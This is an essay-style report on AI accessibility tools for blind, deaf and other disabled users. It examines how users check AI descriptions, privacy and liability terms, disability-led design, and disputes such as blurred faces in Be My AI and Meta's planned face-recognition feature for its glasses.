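Many blind people ask someone sighted when a question is important. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants wanted either a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medicine labels and medical reports. A person can look again or admit to being unsure, but asking may mean waiting, owing a favour or revealing something private. Dey and colleagues also point out that people must know in advance which questions will matter. Someone might not ask for help with an ordinary-looking letter and miss the deadline in it.

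Some users blame themselves for the AI's mistakes. "It's garbage in, garbage out," a participant in Sakib and colleagues' study said about taking poor photos. Their self-blame is partly fair, since Garg and colleagues found that models were much less accurate on faulty photos. But blind people often can't tell whether the photo or the model was at fault, and sellers know their customers cannot see the screen. A user who blames her own photography also has little reason to complain, so the seller may never learn about the error.

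Users can also be confident in wrong answers. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research on object-recognition software. When blind and low-vision participants believed its output, they were almost as certain of wrong answers as of right ones.

One of the six interviewees takes three or four photos of an object from different angles and accepts the answer "bottle" if the app gives it three times. This helps if glare spoiled one photo, but a model that tends to misread a particular label may get it wrong every time. Another scans the barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches, which is a better test because the barcode doesn't depend on the model.

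Sakib and colleagues warn that these methods will not work well with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps such as filling in and submitting a form. An early mistake can affect every later step. By the time a blind user suspects a problem and calls a sighted volunteer, the agent may already have sent the form.

Reporting errors also takes work. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed described having to find the feedback page, get out a keyboard and type an explanation, and thought companies should pay for this. The seller can use the report to improve the product, but the user has spent more time on a wrong answer.

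### Comparing several answers at once

Software could do some of the comparing for users. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine difficult images, including blurry photos and complicated charts. For each image, participants got a single description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a combined version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

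| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants found about five times as many false or speculative claims with the combined version as with a single description. They also raised more false alarms, but these made up a smaller share of what they flagged. Participants who got only one description had little basis for judging it. One trusted a description of a chart because "it sounded more factual", although descriptions of that chart had some of the most factual errors in the study.

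These results are promising, but they don't show that participants became five times as likely to catch any particular error, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does. The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three misread a label in the same way, the user will hear that they agree. A correct detail can also seem doubtful if only one model mentions it, as happened with Romania on a map of ancestry.

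Presentation matters because checking takes time. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, especially with a screen reader, and 11 ranked a short summary of agreements and disagreements first among the formats. A list may help people catch more errors but take so long to read that they stop using it.

An app can also show users where an answer came from. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts it used. The paper cautions that these references don't make an answer correct, and that nobody has yet tested whether blind readers can easily use them to check it.

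### Setup, privacy and lost services

Users have to do extra work even when the AI makes no mistakes. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions every day, 47% (about 14 people) had to set them up or request them at least half the time. The figure was 22% for those who used captions less often and 27% for hearing users. The foundation did not ask how long this took or whether it caused tension with colleagues.

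Many people also object to sending private information to a company. In Hanuschock and Silverman's study of preferences for reading sensitive material, 60% of disabled users preferred AI to a human reader if the tool would not save or share the images, but only 17% did if it would share them with a technology company. Among nondisabled users, the figure fell from 60% to 28%. These results undermine the common assumption that disabled people will readily trade their privacy for access.

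Many respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues preferred AI for private matters, but it is less attractive if a company keeps a copy of the image. People may use such tools despite their worries. One person Dey and colleagues interviewed said that "convenience kind of wins" and had become less wary over time.

Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, held focus groups with 20 disabled people, 17 of whom used generative AI. They describe an "accessibility tax" on disabled people, who spend more money, do more checking and give up more personal data. Checking can add to the expense, since comparing two apps may require two subscriptions. Several participants distrusted AI but kept using it because they had no good alternative.

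One deaf student's school did not provide transcription for classes on Zoom, so she used AI transcription instead. She thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course. The AI helped her, but she had to arrange her own access and deal with any errors.

None of these studies measured how often organisations withdraw human help after buying AI. Withdrawing that help would make users rely on the AI more often and take away the people best placed to check its answers. A university that replaces a human captioner with AI might save money while its deaf students spend their evenings checking the captions against the lecture slides.

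### What users agree to

Sellers can also use their contracts to leave users with the losses from errors. On Apple's App Store, Be My Eyes advertises that Be My AI can help "in a wide variety of situations", from checking make-up before a night out to translating text. But users agree in the company's *Terms of Service* not to rely on the app in critical situations that could put them at risk of loss or injury. The terms also limit the company's liability and users' options in a dispute.

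The advertisement and the terms don't strictly contradict each other, since checking make-up is hardly critical. But critical uses are hard to separate from ordinary ones in daily life. Blind and low-vision people use AI descriptions most often for reading, and misreading a bill or a medicine bottle could cause loss or injury. The restriction also covers the app's human volunteers. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed calls a volunteer when the AI behaves oddly with money or an important document, which may be the kind of situation the terms exclude.

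A company that gives its service away cannot reasonably insure every answer. It could still put its warning where it would help most, such as on the screen where someone has just photographed a medicine bottle. The warning would also have to work with a screen reader. In the study by Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT showed participants a warning about live navigation that did not work with one.

People who submit a picture of themselves or others also consent to its processing by Be My Eyes and its AI provider, according to the company's summary of an earlier update. This may include what some jurisdictions consider biometric scanning, the analysis of physical features such as a face. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 1 September, has asterisks around bold text so that screen reader users know which words are emphasised. This is thoughtful, but Dey and colleagues want companies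 to explain what happens to an image just before the user sends it, because few people read a separate policy.

Some terms of use do more than limit the developer's liability. The IMAGE Project's *Terms of Use & Privacy Policy* applies to McGill University software that helps blind people explore online graphics. Users must indemnify the university and the developers, which means paying their costs if someone makes a claim against them. The clause mentions death, personal injury, illness and property damage. A blind student trying free research software probably would not expect to take on a university's legal costs. Product liability law may limit how far a developer can rely on such terms.

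## What does disability-led design require, and does it change the result?

Disability-led design means that disabled people decide what a company builds and whether it goes on sale. Companies that write about including disabled people usually describe something weaker, such as having them test a product the company has already designed. There are good reasons to expect better products when disabled people are in charge, but much of the evidence comes from individual cases, and the clearest measurements concern disabled people's data rather than their leadership.

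### A demand for consent

In his 1998 book *Nothing about us without us*, James Charlton writes that he learned the phrase in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa. They had heard it from an Eastern European speaker at an international conference on disability rights. CCRW's *Understanding Nothing About Us Without Us* traces the words to a Polish slogan about a much older constitution, which required the nobles' parliament to consent to every new law. Charlton does not say that the speaker was Polish, so the link is plausible but unproven.

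If that account is right, the slogan began as the nobles' demand for a veto over laws. A company that only consults people can still sell a product they object to.

### Dongles, exoskeletons and imagined users

Liz Jackson, a disabled design strategist, coined the term "disability dongle" and defined it in *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (2019) as a well-meant and elegant but "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had." The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn* applies the term to gloves that turn American Sign Language into speech. It also criticises a $40,536 stair-climbing wheelchair, questioning whether it would fit in an ordinary car. Someone whose friends live in buildings without lifts might still want one, so disabled people can disagree about whether a product is a dongle.

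Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology and an amputee, criticises technoableism, the belief behind many of these products. Kinross, in *What needs fixing?*, quotes her definition, a belief in technology that "considers the elimination of disability a good thing." One example is the exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk. In a book extract published in Public Seminar (2023), Shew argues that an exoskeleton makes a disabled person adjust to a building with stairs, while a wheelchair requires the building to change. Yet the press covers exoskeletons far more than other mobility devices. In *How To Get A Story Wrong* (2022), Shew accepts that exoskeletons may sometimes be useful, but objects that engineers treat disabled people as an interesting challenge and leave the stairs in place.

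*Design Practices* (2020), a chapter of Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice*, describes a "spiral of exclusion" in which designers imagine users much like themselves and build for them. Other people find the product hard to use and stay away, so the company's user research mostly reaches people the product already suits. A captioning company could survey thousands of its customers and learn little about Deaf signers.

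Costanza-Chock's alternative is design justice. The definition quoted in HASTAC's *Introduction of Sasha Costanza-Chock’s Design Justice* covers both a way of analysing who gets the benefits and burdens of a design and a community that wants to share them more fairly. The Design Justice Network (2018) commits its members to centring the people directly affected by the outcome.

Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, question the assumption that a good device lets a disabled person manage alone. They argue that everyone depends on things like roads and electricity, but only disabled people's dependence is stigmatized. They studied three disabled colleagues in a government office who divided tasks according to what each did well. One of them, Abby, pushed Crissy's wheelchair while Crissy described their surroundings.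 A designer who thought only about Abby's independence might have built her a navigation app and missed how much the two women already helped each other.

The same paper criticises Be My Eyes for treating blind users as "requesters" when they call a sighted volunteer, although they do part of the work by taking the picture and explaining what they need.

Independence still matters to many people. Branham gives the example of a wearable device that directs a blind traveller through an airport, replacing a human guide. Some travellers would miss the guide, but others would be glad to walk alone, just as many blind people prefer AI to a human reader for private letters. Bennett and colleagues allow for both preferences because they present interdependence as a complement to independence, not as a rule. An airport that buys the device should therefore keep guides for people who want them.

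### Five questions for a company

These ideas are of little use to a buyer who cannot check whether a company follows them. Five questions make it fairly easy to tell leadership by disabled people from weaker arrangements.

| | Unpaid testing | Consultation | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The company, before testers arrive | The company, after asking disabled people | Disabled people, who may decide that no product is needed |
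| Who is paid? | The company's staff | Staff, and sometimes advisers | Disabled people, at professional rates |
| Who can stop a release? | The company | The company, even if advisers object | Disabled people with written authority |
| Who owns the data? | The company | The company, within agreed limits | The contributors or an organisation they control |
| Who sees the test results? | The company | Advisers, perhaps in confidence | A disabled people's organisation that can publish them |

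**Choosing the problem** matters most because every later decision depends on it. An organisation of blind people that wanted easier bus journeys might ask the bus company to announce every stop. An app developer is unlikely to suggest this because it wouldn't give them a product to sell.

**Pay** is simple to check, because a buyer can ask how much a company pays its co-designers. In *Disability Dongle* (2022), a CASTAC essay written with Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams, Jackson compares "co-designers" with American "student-athletes", a label that college sport's governing body adopted in 1964 to keep athletes outside employment protections such as workers' compensation. Jackson says that "whatever falls after the hyphen is systemically uncompensated." This is too sweeping, since some companies do pay co-designers.

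Unpaid work also happens inside companies. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of 25 AI practitioners, reports that companies relied on informal groups of volunteers to cover disability. When a bad design wins praise, disabled people outside companies often explain its problems without pay, which Touretteshero's *Dongle or No Dongle?* describes as exhausting.

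**A veto** is the hardest of the five to get, because a company that carries the legal and financial risk will not readily let outsiders cancel a product. It could agree to something narrower, such as letting a panel of blind people block the release of a medicine-label reader that gets more than a set number of doses wrong.

Companies need disabled people's data, and *Including Disability in Datasets and AI Development* (Kamikubo, 2024) notes that such datasets are scarce. People who record their speech for a company could therefore ask for a lot in return, especially if they negotiated through an organisation. But strict control over recordings can make sharing them harder, and the Speech Accessibility Project could run its competition only because 22 teams could use the same recordings.

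Outsiders can compare a product with its advertising if they have access to its test results. If the FTC was right about what accessiBe's own testers found, an organisation of blind people that had those results could have warned website owners years earlier.

Employing disabled people does not settle any of these questions. For *The Accessibility Paradox*, Marathe and Piper (2025) interviewed 20 blind and low-vision workers at technology companies and found a persistent gap between the employers' accessibility efforts and the workers' own experience on the job. Disabled people may also lose credit for their ideas. Eldar Yusupov, a disabled copywriter, came up with IKEA's prize-winning ThisAbles project, but according to the CASTAC essay, the marketing campaign presented him as a user.

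### What companies write about participation

In *Rhetoric vs Responsibility*, Marathe, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how companies describe disabled people's part in AI. They collected 126 public blog posts and news articles from 2016 to 2025 by 11 US companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Waymo. They found the articles through each company's own search page and removed product announcements and anything not about accessibility. They then used critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording presents who acts and who holds power, and sorted the material into themes.

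Disabled people appeared as beneficiaries, sources of inspiration, testers, co-creators and suppliers of data, but almost never as people with authority over a product's direction. Even where a company described co-design, it decided who could take part. Some companies also used the slogan "Nothing About Us Without Us", by which Polish nobles had meant a veto, without giving disabled people one.

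Google's Project Euphonia collects recordings of atypical speech and appealed for 5,000 more samples. Marathe and colleagues call this relationship extractive because disabled people supply the data for products that companies may later sell back to them. The term fairly describes who controls the data, but people with speech disabilities have also gained a lot from speech recognisers trained on such recordings, so some contributors may think the exchange worthwhile.

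The articles gave AI a much more active part, presenting it as repairing inaccessible content, extending people's abilities, assisting them willingly and making them independent. Marathe and colleagues object that repairing content afterwards doesn't stop companies from publishing inaccessible content. They also point out that the companies' ethical commitments are voluntary. In February 2025, for example, Google removed its outright bans on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.

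The study covers what companies publish, not their internal documents, so it could miss a blind executive with real power. But companies have good reason to publicise such executives, so their near-absence from the 126 articles suggests they may be rare. The corpus leaves out non-profits and firms that specialise in assistive technology, where disabled leaders may be more common. It also ends before Google released SL2T, a sign language tool that a Deaf employee conceived.

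*Critical Approaches to AI and Accessibility Capacity Building* (Lewthwaite and Coverdale, 2026) reports on a British workshop where 48 accessibility leaders, researchers and practitioners concluded that AI companies and policymakers exclude disabled communities from design and governance. Their conclusion agrees with the American articles, though it is the informed opinion of people who chose to attend.

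### A shoe to replace the white cane

Vibrating shoes for blind people are a useful comparison because several teams have built them, involving blind people to different degrees. In 2011, Anirudh Sharma, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, began work on what became Lechal, a shoe that gives directions by vibrating. The company complained on its website that the white cane had "changed little in more than 100 years". As the CASTAC essay points out, the cane may have changed little because it is reliable, reasonably cheap and does what its users need.

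Soon afterwards, students in Texas appeared on ABC News with similar shoes that would supposedly make canes unnecessary. One student demonstrated them while blindfolded and said it would be great if someone besides her wore them.

Lechal did go on sale. In the essay's analysis, its verified Amazon ratings averaged 2.5 stars out of 5, and one customer could not get it to navigate despite recalibrating it repeatedly. Six of the seven unverified reviews came from accounts that had never reviewed anything else. The Amazon and Best Buy listings no longer work.

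The Austrian company Tec-Innovation started from a different problem. Co-founder Kevin Pajestka had a neighbour with Parkinson's disease who could fall at a kerb or a small step. His partner, Markus Raffer, became interested because of his own visual impairment. Their €3,200 product, Innomake, detects obstacles with ultrasonic sensors on the shoe and warns the wearer by vibration or sound. The company says disabled people took part "in all stages of development". Honda's start-up Ashirase, which is developing an in-shoe navigation system, mentions "discovery sessions" with blind and low-vision people.

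Jackson, Haagaard and Williams object to both, arguing that the designer still picks the disabled participants, writes the questions and decides which answers count. This is a reasonable criticism of discovery sessions but less convincing for Innomake, because a visually impaired man co-founded the company and presumably has a say in what it sells.

Still, Raffer's involvement is not evidence that the shoe is better. Lechal's navigation feature was in beta testing, so it may have failed mainly because the software was unfinished. A founder with a visual impairment can also misjudge what other people will pay for, particularly when a cane costs much less. To know whether his leadership changed the result, a buyer would want to see how many customers still wear Innomake after a year and whether they trip less often.

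### Evidence on accuracy, use and retention

Phillips and Zhao found that people more often abandon devices chosen without regard to their opinion. This is a good reason to involve a pupil in choosing her communication aid, but a weaker reason to put disabled people in charge of designing one.

The gains in accuracy are better documented, since disabled people's recordings have clearly improved speech recognition. But those people contributed data, which a company can collect without letting them decide anything.

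Leadership may have more effect on which questions researchers ask. Hearing researchers could have checked the main television caption metric against deaf viewers' opinions, but the mostly deaf and hard-of-hearing team at Gallaudet was the first to do so.

Change can also spread through working relationships. Abby, who worked in the office that Bennett and colleagues studied, spent six years building relationships with nondisabled coworkers, and eventually a whole team began making accessible PDFs. Her experience is encouraging, but it comes from one office and shows how much work can fall on one disabled employee.

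*Design Practices* cites a McKinsey analysis of 366 firms, in which US companies with more racially diverse senior executives tended to earn more. For every 10% increase in that diversity, earnings before interest and taxes were 0.8% higher. This is thin support for disability-led design, because the analysis covered race, not disability, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit widely. The paper also cites research in which even diverse teams imagined users from the dominant group unless someone specified otherwise. A company with several disabled designers would still need to write down that its app must work for, say, a deafblind person using a braille display.

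The evidence against disability simulation, a common substitute for participation, is firmer. In a simulation, designers wear a blindfold or spend a day in a wheelchair to learn what disability is like. Shew cites several studies in which this made people think disabled people were less competent, probably because participants experience something like the first day of a new disability, before anyone has had time to adapt. A blindfolded designer learns very little about a woman who has used a cane for 20 years, and may build her something she doesn't need.

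A stronger test of leadership would give similar budgets to teams led by disabled people and teams that only consult them, then compare error rates and how many people still use each product a year later. This would be expensive, and the teams would differ in other ways, so buyers will probably have to keep relying on case studies.

### Small panels, disagreement and time

A panel of eight disabled people can find serious faults in a product, even though critics of participation are right that it cannot represent millions. If one deafblind tester cannot open an app's settings with a braille display, the company has learned that the settings are broken. Finding out how many customers would prefer a different voice requires a much larger survey. A panel also has no mandate to approve a product on behalf of disabled people, so companies should deal with disabled people's organisations as well.

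Leaving disabled people out does not make a design team more representative. Costanza-Chock argues that designers always favour some users over others, usually without saying so. A company that rejects a panel of eight disabled people as too small to be representative may be relying on four engineers who have never used a screen reader.

Disabled users also disagree. *Access InContext* (2025) notes that accessibility researchers have reached no consensus on whether to write "disabled people" or "people with disabilities", and that personal preferences differ. Shew asks what an amputee, a blind person, someone with dyslexia and someone with bipolar disorder have in common that puts them in one category. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem with a setting, such as one that lets each person choose captions on a shared screen or on their own phone. Other choices affect everyone, including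 whether a hospital pays for interpreters or an app. Deaf organisations have set out conditions for that choice. *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems* (2019) argues that experts have a responsibility to respond when community organisations raise concerns.

Disabled leaders can get design decisions wrong too. A blind founder may know little about deafblind people's needs, and leadership by one group of disabled people can leave another no better off.

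Participation takes time. A company has to find people, pay them, book interpreters, prepare accessible documents and sometimes redo finished work. For a small firm with a few months' money left, that could decide whether the product comes out. But time may not be the usual reason for neglecting accessibility. When *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) examined what stopped practitioners from adding accessibility features, six participants named their organisation's priorities, three named technical difficulties, one named time and one named funding. These numbers are small and concern features rather than participation, but they suggest that some companies could afford the work and choose to do something else.

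Participation also takes up disabled people's time, which companies seldom count. Someone who already spends her evening checking an app's answers may not want to join its advisory panel as well. Paying her would help, and so would asking her while her answer can still change the company's main decisions.

### Building the tool yourself

Some disabled people no longer wait for a company to consult them and instead describe the software they need to an AI coding assistant, which writes it. Suppose a blind woman listens to podcasts on an app whose buttons have no labels for her screen reader to read. She can ask the assistant for a simple player, try it with her screen reader and report each fault until it works. She chooses the problem, sees every test result and can stop the project, but she isn't paid for her work.

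A blind builder is also well placed to catch the coding assistant's mistakes. When Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 websites, none was fully accessible, and an owner using a mouse would probably not have noticed. A blind builder would soon find a button with no name for her screen reader to read out, but she might not discover that the text is too pale for someone with low vision. A tool that suits its maker can therefore still shut out other disabled people.

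In *Band-aid accessibility* (November 2026), the web accessibility specialist Eggert supports people who build tools in this way, although he is sceptical of large language models and would not use one to create something himself. He reviews dozens of projects a year and says he has rarely seen quality as low as in 2026. Screen reader users have spent years asking developers to fix their products, often with no result, and he writes that many of them now feel able to solve accessibility problems themselves for the first time. They also know better than most developers how a screen reader should move through a page.

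Eggert worries mainly about what happens later. If the podcast company adds transcripts, the woman's homemade player will not have them until she adds them too. If the company changes its service, her player may stop working. The assistant may also become more expensive, and she would be paying for access that sighted listeners get with the original app. Eggert calls this a disability tax.

Self-built tools might make mainstream products worse. Eggert fears that companies will put off accessibility work because they expect disabled people to fix the gaps themselves, and that disabled people will end up using separate software from everyone else. He also relays a concern that AI companies will use these projects to distract from their own ethical problems. He offers no figures on how many people build such tools or whether companies have cut back on accessibility work, so these are predictions.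 They are believable because companies were postponing that work long before they could point to self-built tools as a reason.

Paulo Condado's speech app shows how closely a self-built tool can fit one person's life, but he is a researcher and an experienced programmer. Coding assistants may let people without his training try something similar. Eggert hopes these assistants will also draw more disabled people into programming. He suspects that discrimination in computer education has kept their numbers down.

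He wants companies to make their own products accessible, listen to disabled users and hire blind interface specialists. He doubts that most would let a blind developer lead the design of a website or app, because they think of an interface mainly as something to look at.

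## How are accessibility claims used in arguments over deploying AI?

Companies and trade groups often cite disabled people's needs when they argue for releasing an AI system or against restricting one. Even a true accessibility claim may not justify deployment, because the disputed part of a product is often not the part that helps disabled people. Blind users had a strong case for face descriptions in 2023, when OpenAI stopped its model from providing them, but Meta has a much weaker case for glasses that can name strangers.

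### Four steps from a benefit to a deployment

Supermarket managers who want to track every shopper with cameras might argue that the cameras will guide blind customers to the right shelf. That argument requires four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| The system helps disabled people | Tests with the people who will use it, with errors counted | Blind customers find more of what they came for |
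| The help depends on this deployment | A comparison with what they have now | No app they already own gives the same directions |
| No less harmful means would do | Trials of alternatives that cost other people less | Neither a member of staff nor a digital shelf map works as well |
| Disabled people want it on these terms | Support from disabled people's organisations that know the terms | They agree, knowing that the shop will keep the footage |

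If a step fails, the cameras may still be worth having for another reason, such as catching shoplifters, but the managers should then argue for them on that basis. Even if all four steps hold, the benefit to blind customers has to outweigh everyone's loss of privacy.

Opponents also have a burden of proof. If they want to take away a tool that disabled people already use, they should be able to say what those people will use instead.

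### Blurred faces in Be My AI

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was among the first people to try Be My AI in 2023. He used it to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom and to ask about photos on social media. Then the app stopped describing people's faces, with the explanation that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. He told a reporter that he should have the same information as a sighted person, according to the Deccan Herald. The app could still describe surroundings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

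OpenAI, which supplied the model, had several reasons. The model could recognise some public figures, and Illinois and European countries require companies to get consent before using people's biometric information. The model might also misjudge someone's gender or mood, or misidentify a person who was only slightly famous.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes replied that it wanted basic descriptions of faces, so that blind people could check their own appearance and enjoy family photos. It was not asking for identification, which it agreed raised difficult legal questions. OpenAI acknowledged that testers had repeatedly asked for these descriptions, and that sighted people get the same information by looking in a mirror.

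This claim does well on most of the steps. Testers found the descriptions useful, though nobody seems to have published figures on their accuracy. The help depended on the deployment, because people lost it when OpenAI changed the model. They could still call a sighted volunteer, but not everyone wants a stranger to look at a private photo. Be My Eyes was also proposing a less harmful design, since a model can describe a man's beard without identifying him, though it could still guess his mood or gender wrongly. The evidence that blind people wanted this came from early-access testers rather than a vote by an organisation of blind people, but the testers made a specific request and knew what they were missing.

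Blind users have since regained much of what they asked for, but in late 2024 they still could not rely on getting it because VisionPal's refusals were inconsistent.

### What Meta's glasses already do

Many blind people use Meta's smart glasses every day, and their experience is the best argument against opposing all such products. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), the veteran Donald Overton, who lost his sight in Iraq, describes having a normal dinner out with his wife because the glasses read him the menu. He used to carry a backpack full of assistive devices.

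Meta chose that example, but other people report similar benefits. Emeline Lakrout, a legally blind runner and climber, says the glasses leave her less tired at the end of the day, according to CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*. Two women interviewed by BridgingApps use theirs to identify things and read text, and one also likes that she can reach a human agent through them. A legally blind tester for Consumer Reports called the glasses a mixed bag and had trouble finding the pull tab on the packaging.

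These accounts show that a ban on the glasses would deprive some people of substantial benefits, though they can't show how often the glasses are wrong. None of the benefits they describe requires the glasses to identify people.

### The plan to put names to faces

In February 2026, the New York Times reported on an internal Meta document from May 2025 about Name Tag, a feature that would let people wearing smart glasses identify someone they were looking at through Meta's AI assistant. Meta had planned to offer Name Tag to attendees at a conference for the blind before releasing it to the public, but did not do so, according to MacRumors (2026). The document also proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to object would be busy with other things.

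In *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026), Ariana Aboulafia, who leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" for face recognition in the glasses. Meta was considering two versions of the feature. One would identify only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, while the other would identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Aboulafia argues that the broader version would intrude on privacy far more than the face recognition apps that some blind people already use.

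On the day the story broke, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC to investigate (EPIC, 2026). In April, 75 organisations urged Meta to halt the plan and disavow it publicly, in a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a civil liberties group. They feared that stalkers could identify strangers, and that anyone could name the people at a protest or a clinic. According to Quartz, they also opposed a safer version, ruling out "product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards."

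In June, the magazine WIRED found face recognition code in the Meta AI app, which was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). According to Android Authority, a spokesperson said that Meta had shipped nothing to consumers, had made no final decision and was not building a central database of faces.

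Meta continued to defend facial recognition in its AI glasses. In July, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind people's top request was to know who was in the room, and stressed that they were asking about people they knew. Veterans with brain injuries had also asked for help remembering whom they were talking to, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*.

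In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of selling glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They gave the company until 25 November to answer their questions (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have released Name Tag or ruled it out.

### How far the blind users' request goes

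The benefit Bosworth describes is plausible, since a blind woman who walks into a meeting may not know her manager is there until he speaks. But Meta has not shown how often Name Tag would get a name right, and a wrong name presented as certain could lead her to tell a secret to the wrong person.

Some blind people already use apps that recognise faces, so part of this help does not depend on Meta. Glasses would be more convenient because she would not have to point a phone at her colleagues.

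There are also less harmful ways to provide it. Her colleagues could say their names when she comes in, which wouldn't reduce anyone's privacy, but they would have to remember to do it. Or friends who agreed could store a photo on her own device, and the glasses would identify only them. The glasses would still have to scan strangers' faces to rule them out, and would need to delete those scans at once. This would meet the request as Bosworth reported it, which is much narrower than identifying everyone with a public Instagram account.

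The evidence that blind people want Name Tag on Meta's terms is thin because it is mostly an executive's summary of what they ask for. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey found that disabled people are much less willing to use AI to read sensitive material when a technology company gets the images. According to Aboulafia, the foundation has called Meta's glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence."

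Meta planned to release the feature to blind users first and then to everyone. Starting with blind users could have been a sensible way to test it with the people who needed it most. But according to Aboulafia, Meta sold 7 million pairs of its AI glasses in 2025, and most of the buyers can presumably see. BridgingApps notes that wearers can already tell Meta they are blind, so the company could have tried to limit the feature to blind users, though some sighted people would lie to get it.

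Disabled people would also bear some of the harm. Aboulafia points out that the only sign that the glasses are recording is a small light, which a blind passer-by cannot see. Disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from partners, and Name Tag might be especially dangerous for a disabled woman hiding from an abusive ex-husband.

The privacy groups' case is strongest against the version that recognises strangers. The ACLU of Massachusetts lists many people whom the feature could endanger, from immigrants to corporate executives, but its announcement does not mention the blind people who might want it. By rejecting every design change, the coalition also rejects a tool that recognises only a blind person's consenting friends. It may have a good reason, since a stranger cannot tell which version someone is wearing, and Meta could widen the feature later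 with a software update. Still, blind people who want the narrow version deserve an answer to that request.

### Is it ableist to oppose AI writing?

National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo) is an American non-profit that challenged people to write 50,000 words of fiction each November. Around the start of September 2024, it published a statement declining to support or condemn AI. But it added that categorical condemnation of AI had "classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media reported. It argued that some writers cannot afford a human editor and that some brains need outside help to achieve certain goals.

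After an angry response, NaNoWriMo added a paragraph acknowledging that "bad actors" in AI were harming writers. It also said AI was too broad a category to endorse or reject as a whole. NaNoWriMo still argued in the revised text, reproduced by the science fiction news site File 770 (2024), that condemning AI outright would ignore ableism.

Many disabled writers criticised NaNoWriMo for implying that they needed AI to write, according to Dataconomy (2024). Three members of its Writers Board resigned, including the novelist Daniel José Older. He pointed out that one of NaNoWriMo's sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold writing software with generative AI, and accused the organisation of using the language of injustice to shield its business interests, The Week reports. The sponsorship gave NaNoWriMo a reason to want people to believe its claim about ableism, though it does not make the claim false.

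A survey from May 2024, a few months before the dispute, suggests that the objectors were not unusual. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2025), which reports the results, compared 54 queer disabled fiction writers with 75 other fiction writers. The queer disabled writers expected generative AI to have a more negative effect, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Only three of them had ever used it. They could also less easily afford to lose income, since their median income from writing was $695.50, compared with $3,000 for the others. One feared for their writing career because disability made other work hard to find.

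The survey's findings cannot be generalized to all disabled writers. The researchers recruited people through online writers' groups and social media. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of disability, because everyone in the group of 54 was queer as well as disabled, and some of the other 75 were disabled too.

News coverage focused on disabled writers who opposed the statement, but some disabled people value AI's help with their words. *AI and Accessibility* (2026), from the Consumer Technology Association, an American trade group, includes interviews with AAC users. One, who does not always write in full sentences, said AI helped him get his message across. Another praised AI grammar tools but warned that their edits "can change what you are really trying to say".

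The first step of NaNoWriMo's argument is therefore plausible, at least for help with spelling and grammar. The second step is weaker, because a dyslexic novelist can use a grammar checker at home whatever other writers think of AI. Her access is at risk only when disapproval of AI becomes a rule against using it. A magazine that rejected every story written with any help from AI might turn away one whose author had used it only to correct her spelling.

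But the magazine could solve this by allowing spelling help and dictation while banning generated prose. NaNoWriMo's own point about the breadth of AI supports narrow rules like this, and does not show that critics of AI-written fiction are ableist. The organisation could also have found volunteers to read drafts for people who could not afford an editor. Its statement cited no disabled writers or disabled people's organisations, and the disabled writers who replied in public mostly rejected it.

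### Trade groups and regulation

In debates about regulation, people can use an accessibility claim to warn that a law would take help away from disabled people. To support this argument, they would have to name a product that helps, show that the law would remove or worsen it, explain why an exemption would not work, and show that disabled people oppose the law.

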